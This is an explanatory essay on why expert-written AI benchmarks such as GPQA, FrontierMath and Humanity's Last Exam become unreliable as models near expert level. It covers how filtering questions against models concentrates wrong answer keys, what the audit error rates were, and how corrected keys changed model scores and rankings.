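# Limits of expert-written benchmarks as AI performance approaches expert level

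## What expert-written benchmarks are and how they are made

An expert-written benchmark is a fixed set of questions and reference answers that specialists write to measure what an AI system knows and can work out. Developers and outside evaluators run a system on the questions, compare its responses with the reference answers and publish the percentage that match. Three such benchmarks come up often in discussions of AI progress since 2023: GPQA, on biology, physics and chemistry; FrontierMath, on mathematics up to research level; and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), on more than a hundred subjects, including classical ballet and quantum mechanics.

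The method works as long as the question writer is more reliable than the system being tested. One HLE question asks how many paired tendons are supported by a small paired bone beside a hummingbird's tail muscles. If a system that is weak in anatomy gives a different number from the writer's, the system is almost certainly wrong. If a system that is as good at anatomy as the writer gives a different number, either could be wrong, and the system loses the point in both cases. As systems improve, they make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes in the answer key remain, so those mistakes account for a growing share of the lost points.

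A few terms recur. An *item* is one question together with its reference answer and, where the author supplied one, a written solution. The reference answers form the *answer key*. A *grader*, which can be a person, a short program or another AI model, compares each response with the key. For a benchmark of n items the score is

S = (1/n) × [g(r₁, k₁) + g(r₂, k₂) + … + g(rₙ, kₙ)]

where rᵢ is the system's response to item i, kᵢ is the key's entry for that item, and g equals 1 if the grader accepts the two as the same answer and 0 otherwise. The true answer does not occur in the formula. It affects the score only through k, which is a specialist's belief about it.

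A *human baseline* is the score that people of stated expertise reach on the same items under stated conditions, such as a time limit or web access. A benchmark reaches *saturation* when leading systems score so near the top that it no longer distinguishes between them. This tends to happen quickly. A speaker in *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast from Epoch AI, which researches AI progress, says most benchmarks stay useful for months and the really good ones for a year or two.

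### From collected exams to commissioned questions

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, the predecessor of all three sets, as a broad test of academic and professional knowledge. Graduate and undergraduate students collected 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from free online sources, including practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the United States Medical Licensing Examination.

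Many of MMLU's questions come from human exams, so its scores can be roughly compared with human performance. Workers from Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score 89.8%, using the accuracy of real candidates at the 95th percentile where they had a figure (about 87% for the medical exam) and an educated guess where they had none. The largest version of GPT-3, the strongest OpenAI language model they could test, scored 43.9%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

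They expected MMLU to be "an enduring and informative goalpost", although their paper opens with two earlier language tests, GLUE and SuperGLUE, on which models had matched people within about a year. MMLU lasted longer, but Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) point out in *Humanity's Last Exam* that by 2025 the best models scored over 90% on it. That is slightly above the estimated expert level, and it left little room to tell strong systems apart.

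Benchmark makers began asking people with advanced training to write new questions in 2023, starting with GPQA, and this became the usual practice as models passed 90% on MMLU. Collecting more exam questions would not have helped much, because models had already reached the highest level that licensing exams and university courses test. Questions published online with their answers may also be in a model's training data.

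### GPQA

GPQA stands for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, where "Google-proof" means that a web search should not be enough to answer the questions. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents that uses GPQA for evaluation, describes its contents. Specialists with PhDs in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the questions, which form three nested sets: an extended set of 546, the main set of 448, and a subset of 198 called Diamond, which most evaluators report.

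Other specialists in the same field then tried to answer the questions, as did skilled outsiders, who had PhDs in different sciences and unrestricted access to the web. Each validator had to choose an option, much as a candidate would, and the makers could then compare that choice with the author's. According to Vals AI, a company that runs its own model evaluations and has since moved GPQA to its archive, a question qualified for Diamond if the specialist validators answered it correctly and no more than one of three outsiders did.

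With four options, two specialists guessing at random would both choose the keyed answer one time in sixteen, so their agreement with the key is decent evidence that it is right, or at least that three trained people think alike. Three outsiders guessing at random would meet the "no more than one" condition about 84% of the time, so this condition removes questions on which searching helps but has little effect on the others.

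*USA* reports human baselines for Diamond of about 65% for specialists and 34% for outsiders. These figures can hardly be right for Diamond, because its makers chose those 198 questions on the basis that specialists had answered them correctly.

GPQA's makers built it primarily for research on scalable oversight, a purpose Belshaw repeats in the title of *GPQA is difficult enough to be useful for scalable oversight research*. This research studies how people can supervise AI systems whose answers they cannot easily check for themselves. Its experiments need questions that specialists can answer but clever outsiders cannot, even with a search engine, because the outsiders stand in for the human supervisors. For this purpose, the outsiders' failure matters at least as much as any model's success.

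People have since used Diamond for other purposes. Belshaw's page charts models' Diamond scores against their price, and *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) treats Diamond as a test of graduate-level scientific reasoning on which shallow lookup does not help. A post on the website of NYU, where the project began, gives the inference behind such uses: as accuracy rises, the models have more of the knowledge and skill "that we think are needed to answer the questions". The "we think" is a fair hedge, because people decide what a question requires by considering how a person would solve it, and a model may solve it another way.

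### FrontierMath

Random guessing on four-option questions earns a quarter of the marks on average. FrontierMath uses an answer format that avoids this. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), which announced the set for Epoch AI, describes hundreds of new, unpublished problems by more than 60 mathematicians, including professors, International Mathematical Olympiad question writers and Fields medallists. A typical problem takes a specialist hours, and some take days.

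Every answer must be an exact integer, a matrix, or an expression in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra, so that a computer can check it. Answers must also be "guessproof", meaning that someone who has not done the mathematics has less than a 1% chance of guessing correctly, so they are large numbers or complicated objects. One published sample involves Artin's conjecture on primitive roots, and another requires the solver to construct a polynomial of degree 19 with a particular structure. These requirements exclude much of what mathematicians do, because it ends in a proof, which a script can't check the way it compares numbers.

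In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model may use up to a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to reason and run Python code. It then submits a short program that returns its answer within 30 seconds. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong or missing answer earns none. The model has to explain its reasoning before it submits, but the explanation is not scored.

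Other mathematicians review each problem before it enters the set. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, reviewers verify that the problem is correct, look for ambiguities, and rate its difficulty. They also judge whether a solver could guess the answer or reach it by a shortcut, which requires knowing the answer. GPQA validators, by contrast, had to produce an answer themselves. Following someone's argument is easier than finding one, but it also makes it easier to repeat that person's mistake. Second reviews of a random sample found some errors, and Epoch AI made much larger corrections in June 2026.

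Few people can do this reviewing. Epoch AI asked Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, for his impressions, and he said that the problems he looked at were outside his area and "all looked like things I had no idea how to solve". Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, thought that anyone other than a real expert in the relevant area would need a graduate student in a nearby field, a modern AI system and algebra software to solve them. So however eminent the contributors are as a group, usually only a problem's author and a few others in the same area are competent to check it.

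The problems fall into four tiers of difficulty. According to Live Science's *AI outsmarted 30 of the world's top mathematicians at secret meeting*, the first three cover undergraduate, graduate and research-level challenges, and Epoch AI added a harder fourth after a model began to make progress on the others. The original collection had 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 50 in Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Corrections in 2026 reduced these to 295 and 43. Twelve of the remaining problems are public, and Epoch AI keeps the rest off the web.

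To complete Tier 4, Epoch AI invited several dozen mathematicians to a two-day symposium in 2025 and paid for their travel. Each had to bring a problem that relied on a technique from their own research. At the meeting, they worked with colleagues in neighbouring fields to make the problems harder to solve with the strategies AI systems were then using. Problems now had to be difficult for AI as well as original and deep. A panel of judges assessed them, and one criterion for the prize was how long the judges expected a problem to remain unsolved by AI.

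OpenAI paid for much of this. It commissioned and owns 300 of the questions, and it had access to their statements and solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch AI withheld for independent testing. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI could see 28 of the 48 non-public Tier 4 problems before the 2026 revision. Because OpenAI has had access to part of the answer key for a benchmark that tests its own models, the withheld problems matter when interpreting those models' scores.

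Besiroglu and colleagues called the set a step toward evaluating whether AI systems have research-level mathematical reasoning. The organisers went further for Tier 4, calling it a yardstick for progress towards "autonomous research capability". No model solved more than 2% of the problems at the launch, so nobody yet had to decide whether a very high score would really show research-level reasoning or progress towards autonomous research.

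### Humanity's Last Exam

HLE returned to the breadth of MMLU with much harder questions. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI, ran the project. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees, wrote the questions. They came from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries. The public set has 2,500 items, and the organisers keep a further private set to detect models that have merely learned the public one. About 24% of the public items are multiple-choice, with at least five options, and the rest require a short exact answer. Around 14% of the public items include an image that the solver has to understand.

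Contributors submitted each question with its answer, a detailed rationale, and their name and affiliation. The rules excluded open-ended questions, matters of opinion, and anything a quick search could answer. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper.

Each draft question had to pass a test against several leading models before a human reviewer saw it. In this step, *filtering against models*, the makers keep only the questions on which current systems fail to match the answer key. For a short-answer question, every model had to fail. Phan and colleagues give two versions of the rule for multiple-choice questions. In the main text, the models had to do worse on average than random guessing. In the appendix, all but one of them had to fail, which allows for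 a lucky guess. GPT-4o judged whether each response matched the author's answer. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields then read the remaining questions in two rounds. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, each with a score from 0 to 5 and comments for the question's author. Reviewers could see the author's answer and rationale, and were told to double-check that the models had got the question wrong. In the second round, the organisers and a group of reviewers who had done careful work earlier reread the questions alongside the first-round comments, and the organisers approved the final selection.

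Neither round of review required anyone to solve the question. The guidance for first-round reviewers gave three to five minutes as the average review time and told them to check whether the answer "makes sense as a possible response". They could stop at that check if they lacked the background or if solving the question would take more than five minutes. Phan and colleagues did not expect reviewers to verify the full accuracy of a rationale if that would take longer than five minutes, and reviewers concentrated on whether the question met the guidelines. A reviewer who doubted an answer could mark the question "unsure". Second-round grades covered scope, difficulty and interest.

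The time limit is understandable, because the reviewers were mostly busy academics with 13,000 questions to read. But while a reviewer can confirm an easy fact in five minutes, a question that needs half an hour of derivation, the sort the organisers most wanted, could enter the set largely on its author's word. The organisers returned to the problem after the review, offering a bounty for reports of errors and running audits in which people tried to solve samples of the questions in full.

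Phan and colleagues called HLE "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind", but they limited their claim about what its scores would show. High accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended, verifiable questions, along with cutting-edge scientific knowledge. It would not by itself suggest that a system can do research on its own, or that it is artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the full range of human intellectual ability. The paper gives no human baseline for the 2,500 questions, and no single person could supply one across a hundred subjects, so "expert-level" is based on who wrote the questions, not on a score that experts achieved.

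### Where human competence enters

People's knowledge gets into these benchmarks at four points, and it does not carry the same weight at each.

- **Composing.** The author has to know the answer and to phrase the question so that only one answer fits. Filtering against models adds a further demand, since the author also has to find something that current systems get wrong. For Tier 4 and parts of HLE that meant drawing on the author's own research, where few others can follow.
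- **Solving.** GPQA's makers had other specialists work the questions independently. The reviewers of FrontierMath verified problems whose answers they knew, and HLE admitted questions that nobody except the author had solved.
- **Reviewing.** Someone has to judge whether the wording is ambiguous, whether a shortcut exists, whether the level is right. A reviewer can do much of this without being able to answer the question, which is what made HLE's short reviews workable.
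- **Grading.** A program can compare letters for GPQA, and a script compares mathematical objects for FrontierMath. For HLE, Phan and colleagues use an AI model, o3-mini, because a correct short answer can take several equivalent forms.

The specialists take no part in grading, which relies only on their answer key. HLE's grader, o3-mini, is instructed not to attempt the problem or argue for any answer other than the one in the key. This is a sensible precaution against accepting wrong responses. But if the key is wrong, a system that answers correctly is marked wrong, and nothing in the grading would reveal the mistake.

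## How wrong answers enter the key, and what audits found

People who write benchmark questions make ordinary mistakes, such as dropping a sign, misremembering a source, or leaving out a condition that the answer depends on. *Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on an Arabic-centred AI system, cites a 2021 estimate by Northcutt and colleagues that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels in ten standard test sets were wrong. Most audits of FrontierMath and HLE have since found error rates between 16% and 42%. The specialists who wrote these sets are presumably no more careless than the people who labelled the older ones, so the likelier cause of the higher rates is how the makers selected and checked the questions.

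### Filtering against models favours wrong keys

Suppose contributors submit 1,000 draft questions, 50 of which have a wrong key, and the benchmark's makers discard the drafts on which current models' answers match the key. If the models solve 60% of the 950 sound drafts, 380 of those remain. Faulty drafts are more likely to pass the filter, because a model that finds the true answer doesn't match the wrong key, and neither does a model that makes a different mistake. If models match a wrong key 3% of the time, 48 or 49 of the 50 faulty drafts remain, and the share of faulty questions rises from 5% of the drafts to 11% of the benchmark.

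More generally, let e be the share of drafts with a wrong key, p the share of sound drafts that the models solve, and m the chance that they match a wrong key. After filtering, the share of questions with a wrong key is

e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)(1 − p)]

With e = 5% and m = 3%, the result depends heavily on how good the models are:

| Sound drafts the models solve (p) | Sound drafts kept | Faulty drafts kept | Share of kept questions with a wrong key |
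|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 760 | 48.5 | 6% |
| 60% | 380 | 48.5 | 11% |
| 80% | 190 | 48.5 | 20% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 48.5 | 51% |
| 99% | 9.5 | 48.5 | 84% |

The drafts are equally good in every row. With better models, the filter removes more of the sound questions but keeps the faulty ones, so a filter that did little harm when models were weak can leave errors in half the benchmark's questions once they are strong. A larger panel of models has the same effect. If the makers keep only questions that every model fails, p is the chance that at least one model succeeds, and it rises with each model they add.

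These inputs are only an illustration, since nobody has measured e for raw submissions, but HLE's figures allow a rough check. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts to get a question past the models had a wrong key, and 97% of those passed, then about 3,400 of the 13,000 questions that got through had wrong keys, or 26%. Human reviewers no doubt removed some of these when they cut the set further. An attempt may be a reworded version of an earlier draft, so the 70,000 are not independent. Even so, a modest error rate among contributors could have put wrong keys in a quarter of the questions that reached the reviewers.

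The formula also leaves out how contributors respond to the filter. A contributor whose question the models solve earns nothing for it, but can reword it and try again. The new wording can defeat the models by making the question harder or by making it vaguer. When every model fails, the contributor can't tell from that result whether the question is excellent or their own answer is wrong.

FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, blamed this incentive for what it called "gotcha" questions in HLE. One asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The keyed answer is oganesson, a synthetic element. FutureHouse objected that people have made only five atoms of it, that it is predicted to be a solid, and that some chemists consider it too reactive to count as noble. Published tables of the Earth's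 noble gases, including one from 2002, leave it out. A model that named a natural gas such as radon would be marked wrong, although a geochemist might well give the same answer.

The value of m matters too, because some wrong answers are common. Another HLE question asks how long a single-dose ampoule remains usable after someone punctures it in a sterile environment. The key says one hour. FutureHouse and an outside expert read the relevant pharmacy standard as allowing one hour only for vials, so staff must use an ampoule immediately. They identified a slide from a California pharmacy board meeting as a likely source of the confusion, and it also leads AI research tools to answer "one hour". When models and question writers share a source like this, the filter removes the faulty question more often. If the question gets through, later models can earn a point for repeating the mistake.

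### Reviewers check work that they cannot redo

Human reviewers are supposed to catch the wrong answers that the filter lets through. But HLE's five-minute reviews left too little time to redo a derivation, and FrontierMath's reviewers already knew the answer the author expected.

Long solutions are hard to get right, even for careful people. Suppose an author makes an unnoticed slip in 2% of steps. A 25-step solution will be free of slips only 60% of the time. If a reviewer catches half of the faulty solutions, one answer in five in the key is still wrong. The real numbers will differ by author and field, but an error rate per step that would be trivial in a short exam question is serious in a problem that takes a specialist a day.

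Small mistakes matter more when a script grades a problem by its exact final answer. A wrong constant halfway through a written proof may not affect the theorem, but in a FrontierMath problem it usually changes the final answer, so a minor mistake by the problem's author can make the key wrong.

### FrontierMath: from 1 in 20 to 42%

Before announcing FrontierMath in November 2024, Epoch AI arranged second reviews of a random sample of the problems. Besiroglu and colleagues reported that about 1 in 20 needed correction, and compared this with error rates in other well-known datasets such as ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

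The estimate rose only a little over the next year. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) put the original figure at 7%, counting fatal ambiguities, wrong answers and faults in the scripts that check answers. Epoch AI then knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumed 10% to be safe. Its researcher wanted to estimate how many problems models could solve with unlimited attempts. Across all recorded runs, models had together solved 57% of the problems at least once, and he guessed that this share would level off below 70% with further runs. He attributed 10 points of the remaining 30 to errors and concluded that 20% of the problems were probably too hard for current models. He also picked ten problems that no model had solved and ran GPT-5, then a leading OpenAI model, 100 more times on each without success. With a true error rate of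 42%, faulty problems could account for the whole 30%. The GPT-5 runs don't rule this out, because a model would fail repeatedly whether a problem was very hard or its key was wrong.

In January 2026, model evaluations began to expose errors in individual problems. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes faults in two problems that came to light during the evaluation of GPT-5.2 Pro. One was in the grader, so Epoch AI could rescore old responses, and five OpenAI models gained a point. The other was in the problem statement, so staff reran the corrected version on every model that had scored above 10%, and two solved it. With 48 private Tier 4 problems, each was worth about two percentage points.

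Epoch AI also fixed a public sample problem at that time. Several models had been answering 281718171540, which was correct for the problem as written. The key presumably held the answer to the problem the author had meant to write.

Epoch AI then used AI to review the whole set. A notice dated 11 May 2026 on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that staff believed most of the flags were valid. After a human review, Version 2, released on 12 June, corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in all. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls these "small but critical errors". The final count was higher than the number of AI flags, so the human reviewers also found errors the AI had not flagged.

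Chance is very unlikely to explain the jump from 5% in the 2024 sample to 42%. If 42% of the problems were faulty and the second reviewers caught every fault, the probability of their finding at most one faulty problem in a sample of 20 would be about 0.03%. The set grew after that check, and later problems may have been worse, but the simplest explanation is that most of the errors got past two rounds of human review. By 2026, some models could work through many of the problems from scratch, which few human reviewers had the time or specialised knowledge to do.

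Epoch AI corrected or removed 128 of 300 problems (43%) in Tiers 1–3 and 19 of 50 (38%) in Tier 4. Contributors to Tier 4 had deliberately tried to make their problems hard for AI. If that effort had been the main source of errors, Tier 4 should have had a higher error rate than the lower tiers. The long solutions and exact answers common to all tiers seem a better explanation here. Epoch AI fixed nearly all the faulty problems in the lower tiers but removed 7 of the 19 in Tier 4.

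### Humanity's Last Exam: four audits

FutureHouse published the first large audit of HLE in July 2025. It had found the biology and chemistry questions puzzling when testing its own agents on them, so it asked specialists to check the answers and rationales with help from its research tools. The specialists found that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted the answers to 29% of the text-only questions in those subjects (95% confidence interval ±3.7 points).

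HLE's makers responded with their own review of a subset of questions in biology, chemistry and health. Experts disagreed with the key on about 18% of the questions. The makers added that the figure would rise to 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question, a rule they considered close to FutureHouse's. They also argued that 18% was similar to the rate in other expert-level datasets, because specialists often disagree about complex health topics.

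Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) carried out the largest audit so far, *HLE-Verified*, which covered all 2,500 public questions. They first asked subject experts to judge the problem, the answer and the rationale separately. They also had several leading models attempt each question eight times and compared the results with the key. Internal reviewers then approved 668 questions without changes. For the rest, two independent teams of experts proposed repairs, as did models, and the internal experts chose or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions and left 689 undecided.

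Zhai and colleagues found that about half of the answers in the last two groups were fully valid, so the groups' combined 73% share of HLE is not an error rate. They marked a question for revision even when the only fault was in its rationale, which does not affect scoring. They attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science. An undecided question may depend on an unstated convention, a source they could not consult, or a subject in which they had no expert. In mathematics, they judged 37% of the answers outside the 668 to be wrong. In the humanities and engineering, they mostly labelled the answers uncertain, so the audit provides little evidence of how often the keys in those subjects are wrong.

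Some errors are beyond dispute. One question asked for the dimension of a space of certain differential forms on n-dimensional projective space. Standard theory describes this space as the kernel of a map from a space of dimension (n + 1)² onto one of dimension (n + 1)(n + 2)/2, so the answer is the difference, n(n + 1)/2. The key contained a different formula that looked plausible but gave wrong values for small n. Anyone who has taken a graduate course in algebraic geometry can confirm the correction on paper.

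Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) carried out the fourth audit while gathering physics questions for *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, a study of whether AI monitors can find mistakes in another model's reasoning. They took HLE's text-only physics questions with exact answers, discarded those that tested simple recall, and closely examined the remaining 99. They found that the reference answer was incorrect or physically impossible in 16 of them, and reported the errors to the organisers.

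Auditors also found questions with no single right answer. One uses Basquin's law, which relates the stress on a material to the number of load cycles it survives before breaking. The solver has to assume a maximum number of cycles to get a numerical answer. The question's author assumed 10⁷, but 10⁶ is an equally standard choice in the engineering literature. A model that assumes 10⁶ can be marked wrong even if the rest of its work is correct.

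### Why the error rates differ

| Audit | Questions examined | What counted as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | Random sample of FrontierMath | Needs correction | About 5% |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | All 350 FrontierMath problems | Corrected or removed | 42% |
| FutureHouse, 2025 | HLE chemistry and biology, text only | Literature contradicts the answer | 29 ± 3.7% |
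| HLE's makers, 2025 | HLE biology, chemistry and health | Experts disagree with the key | 18%, or 25% with one dissenter |
| Zhai and colleagues, 2026 | All 2,500 public HLE questions | Fault in problem, answer or rationale | 46% revised, 28% undecided |
| Yeadon and colleagues, 2026 | 99 multi-step HLE physics questions | Answer incorrect or unphysical | 16% |

The HLE results are closer together than they look, because Yeadon and colleagues' 16% covers only wrong reference answers. Of the 90 questions in their main study, they dropped 11 that were inconsistent, too loosely specified, or open to more than one defensible answer, and they corrected the key for 14 of the remaining 79. Counting both kinds of fault, 25 of the 90 questions (28%) were unfit to score a model as they stood.

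*HLE-Verified* implies a similar figure. Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after the revision, and gave separate results for the questions whose problem or answer they had changed. GPT-5.2 gained 38.04 points on the changed questions and 9.95 on the whole set. If its results on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions must be about 26% of the set (9.95 / 38.04). The same calculation gives 26% for four other models, and 24% and 29% for the last two. The 26% is not an exact share of wrong answers, because it includes some questions where the changes only fixed notation and omits any errors that remain among the undecided questions.

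Three groups using different methods reached estimates of 26% to 29% for the questions they examined. The agreement is partly coincidence, since they examined different subjects and one sample of 90 questions leaves a wide margin of error. Even so, it makes 18% look like the low end for HLE and 73% look like a misreading.

The number of reviewers and the rule for combining their opinions also affect which questions are flagged. Suppose three experts review a sound question, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting. They will flag it 14% of the time if one objection is enough, but less than 1% of the time if two must agree. However, requiring two objections can miss a subtle error that only one reviewer sees. HLE's makers can fairly say that a lone dissenter is often mistaken, but in a narrow specialism the dissenter may be the only reviewer who knows the topic well.

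Auditors in different fields also work with different kinds of evidence. A mathematician can usually settle whether an integer is right, but a biologist may have to decide whether a single odd observation refutes a general claim. FutureHouse criticised an HLE question whose keyed answer was that adult snakeflies feed on nectar, because its reviewers found no good source for this and several papers suggested otherwise, though they conceded that someone might once have seen it happen. Whether such a key counts as wrong or only unsupported depends on how the audit defines an error, and in biology these cases can change the total error rate by several points.

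### How corrections changed scores and rankings

Correcting the keys raised scores, as one would expect if models had been losing points for right answers. Zhai and colleagues give these results, in per cent, averaged over five runs on the text-only questions:

| Model | Whole set, original | Whole set, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
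| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

The models' ranking on the whole set stays the same, but the gaps between them change. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 shrinks from 7 points to 5, and DeepSeek V3.2 closes more than half of its gap with Claude Opus 4.5. Anyone using HLE to choose the best model would have made the same choice either way, but would have been misled about how far behind the others were.

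The two leading models gained the least from the revised key, although the strongest models might be expected to gain the most because they had the most right answers to be credited with. The two leaders had already matched the original key on about a fifth of the changed questions, compared with a twelfth for DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1. Perhaps strong models can work out what an author meant despite broken notation. They may also have learned some of the original answers in training, since HLE's questions are public, and a model that learned a wrong answer loses that point when the key is corrected. The published scores are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

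The effect on FrontierMath was larger. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4 under the original version, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The Aggregate Digest (2026), a newsletter that tracks benchmark results, lists it at 82% and 59% under version 2. On Tiers 1–3, the model went from solving about 145 of 290 problems to 235 of 285. The two runs may have differed in settings and luck, but a gain of 90 problems after 123 were corrected suggests that the model had already been solving many of the corrected problems. Epoch AI found that all models scored higher under version 2 but ranked similarly.

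*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports a September 2026 regrading of physics benchmarks that raised scores on HLE's physics questions by about 30 points. GPT-5.6 Sol's average score over four attempts, with tools, rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, and Claude Fable 5's rose from 47.0% to 75.7%. The gap between them grew from 0.3 points to 3. The larger gap may be noise, but wrong keys do narrow the gaps between strong systems, because no system can earn the affected points by answering correctly.

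### Whether audits pull the key towards the models' answers

Nearly all of these audits used models, so they may be circular. If auditors look for errors where models disagree with the key, and then use models to help correct it, they may replace the specialists' answers with the models'. Scores would rise after such an audit whether or not the new key was better.

In *HLE-Verified*, all seven models did at least as well on the repaired questions as on the others, and some did far better, which fits this suspicion. Grok 4.1 scored 43% on the repaired questions and, by the arithmetic above, about 24% on the rest. But the filtering mechanism would also produce this pattern. A question that passed the filter because its key was wrong did not have to be difficult, so once the key is corrected, it should be easier than questions that passed because they were difficult. The scores alone can't show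 which explanation is correct, or how much each contributes.

Zhai and colleagues knew of the risk. They treated the models' answers as a prompt for review, did not accept agreement among models as proof, and left final decisions to experts. But models still had a good deal of influence. Under the instructions for the repair stage, one model received earlier model responses and proposed a correct answer, and another chose among the candidates before the experts decided. An expert who is given a fluent argument for one answer may judge the question differently from one who works without it.

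In one of their published examples, the original author may have been right. The question concerns speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a quick draft model propose text that the main model accepts or rejects. The task is to give the expected acceptance rate when the same model plays both roles. The original answer was less than 1, because graphics processors calculate the two roles slightly differently and produce slightly different numbers. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is correct in theory because the ratio of two identical probabilities is 1. An engineer measuring the rate on real hardware might well see a figure just below 1, which is presumably what the author wanted to test. The revised answer is also the textbook answer that models would be expected to give.

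The auditors also had interests that could have biased their findings. *HLE-Verified* comes from Alibaba employees, many of whom work on the company's Qwen models, and it reports a Qwen model's results on the revised benchmark. If the revision had favoured Qwen, that model should have gained more than its rivals. Qwen3-Max gained 8.2 points on the whole set, where gains ranged from 7.8 to 11.5, and 34 points on the changed questions, where they ranged from 30 to 40. Neither gain was the largest, which is decent evidence against favouritism, although this comparison cannot detect a drift towards answers that all leading models share. FutureHouse builds literature-search tools like the one it used to check HLE, and such tools benefit from a benchmark whose answers agree with the literature. HLE's makers had a reason to prefer the lower estimate of its error rate.

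The best reply to the charge of circularity is that people can confirm some errors without relying on a model, such as the one in the formula for differential forms. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes a more systematic test of this kind of AI review. Mathematicians translated 50 published theorems into a language that a computer can check, and reviewed the translations by hand. They then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra look for mistakes. The models found errors that the human reviewers had missed in 11 of the translations. In seven other cases, the models found that the published paper had omitted an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The mathematicians checked and confirmed these findings themselves.

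Confidence can help auditors decide where to look. Models on HLE often reported high confidence in answers that the key marked wrong, and on the changed questions the mismatch between confidence and accuracy fell sharply after revision. GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 on the 0-to-100 scale that Zhai and colleagues use. Vague or contradictory problem statements instead lower a model's confidence, because the fault is in the text the model is given. Models became 2 to 11 points more confident once the auditors repaired such statements. That shift is small for a reliable warning sign, and a wrong key attached to a clear question does not lower the model's confidence.

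The filtering formula also applies to auditors. It gives the chance that the key is wrong when a model disagrees with it, and that chance rises as models improve. The physics auditors examined 152 such disagreements in three benchmarks built from public sources and blamed the model in only four. OpenAI found something similar in February 2026 when it audited SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark on which it also competes. The benchmark has 500 programming tasks and uses automated tests instead of an answer key. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks OpenAI examined had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those faulty tasks make up at least 16% of the whole set. OpenAI had chosen tasks that models often failed, so the audit doesn't show how many of the tasks that models usually passed were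 also faulty.

An audit that checks only the questions where a model disagrees with the key will miss those where both give the same wrong answer, a gap that *Jais 3* acknowledges in its own audit of Arabic benchmarks. Suppose a quarter of the key's answers are wrong and a model matches one in ten of those. The audit will restore every point the model lost unfairly but leave 2.5 percentage points that it didn't earn. To find these shared errors, auditors would have to draw a random sample of the questions on which models and key agree, and ask experts to solve them without seeing either answer.

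## Grading answers that cannot be matched to a short key

Even an error-free key checks only the final answer. A script can compare two integers almost instantly, but it gives the same mark to a sound derivation, a lucky guess and a memorised result. To assess the reasoning, benchmark makers have to ask for a proof, a report or a diagnosis, and someone competent has to read it. *First Proof* (2026) set AI systems ten unpublished research problems in mathematics, and for now a human expert has to assess the proofs.

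### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

Yeadon and colleagues measured how often solutions contain errors that grading only the final answer would miss. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 79 HLE physics questions in numbered steps, producing 237 solutions. Physicists annotated 174 of these, and two AI models annotated all of them in a structured debate. The lead author resolved disagreements without seeing which side had proposed each label. Each solution received one label for whether the final answer was correct, based on a corrected key where HLE's was faulty, and another for the first step containing a false claim.

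The models reached the right answer in 154 solutions, and 24 of those (16%) contained a false step. Most of the false steps did not invalidate the argument. Eight were in a line of reasoning that the model abandoned or repaired, seven were side remarks, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips too small to change the answer. The argument itself failed in only two solutions (1.3% of the right answers). One of these questions asked whether a resonance frequency of a violin rises or falls when the player fits a mute to the bridge. The model answered "down" because it found that an amplitude, rather than the frequency, decreases. The answer was still right because the mute's extra mass lowers the frequency.

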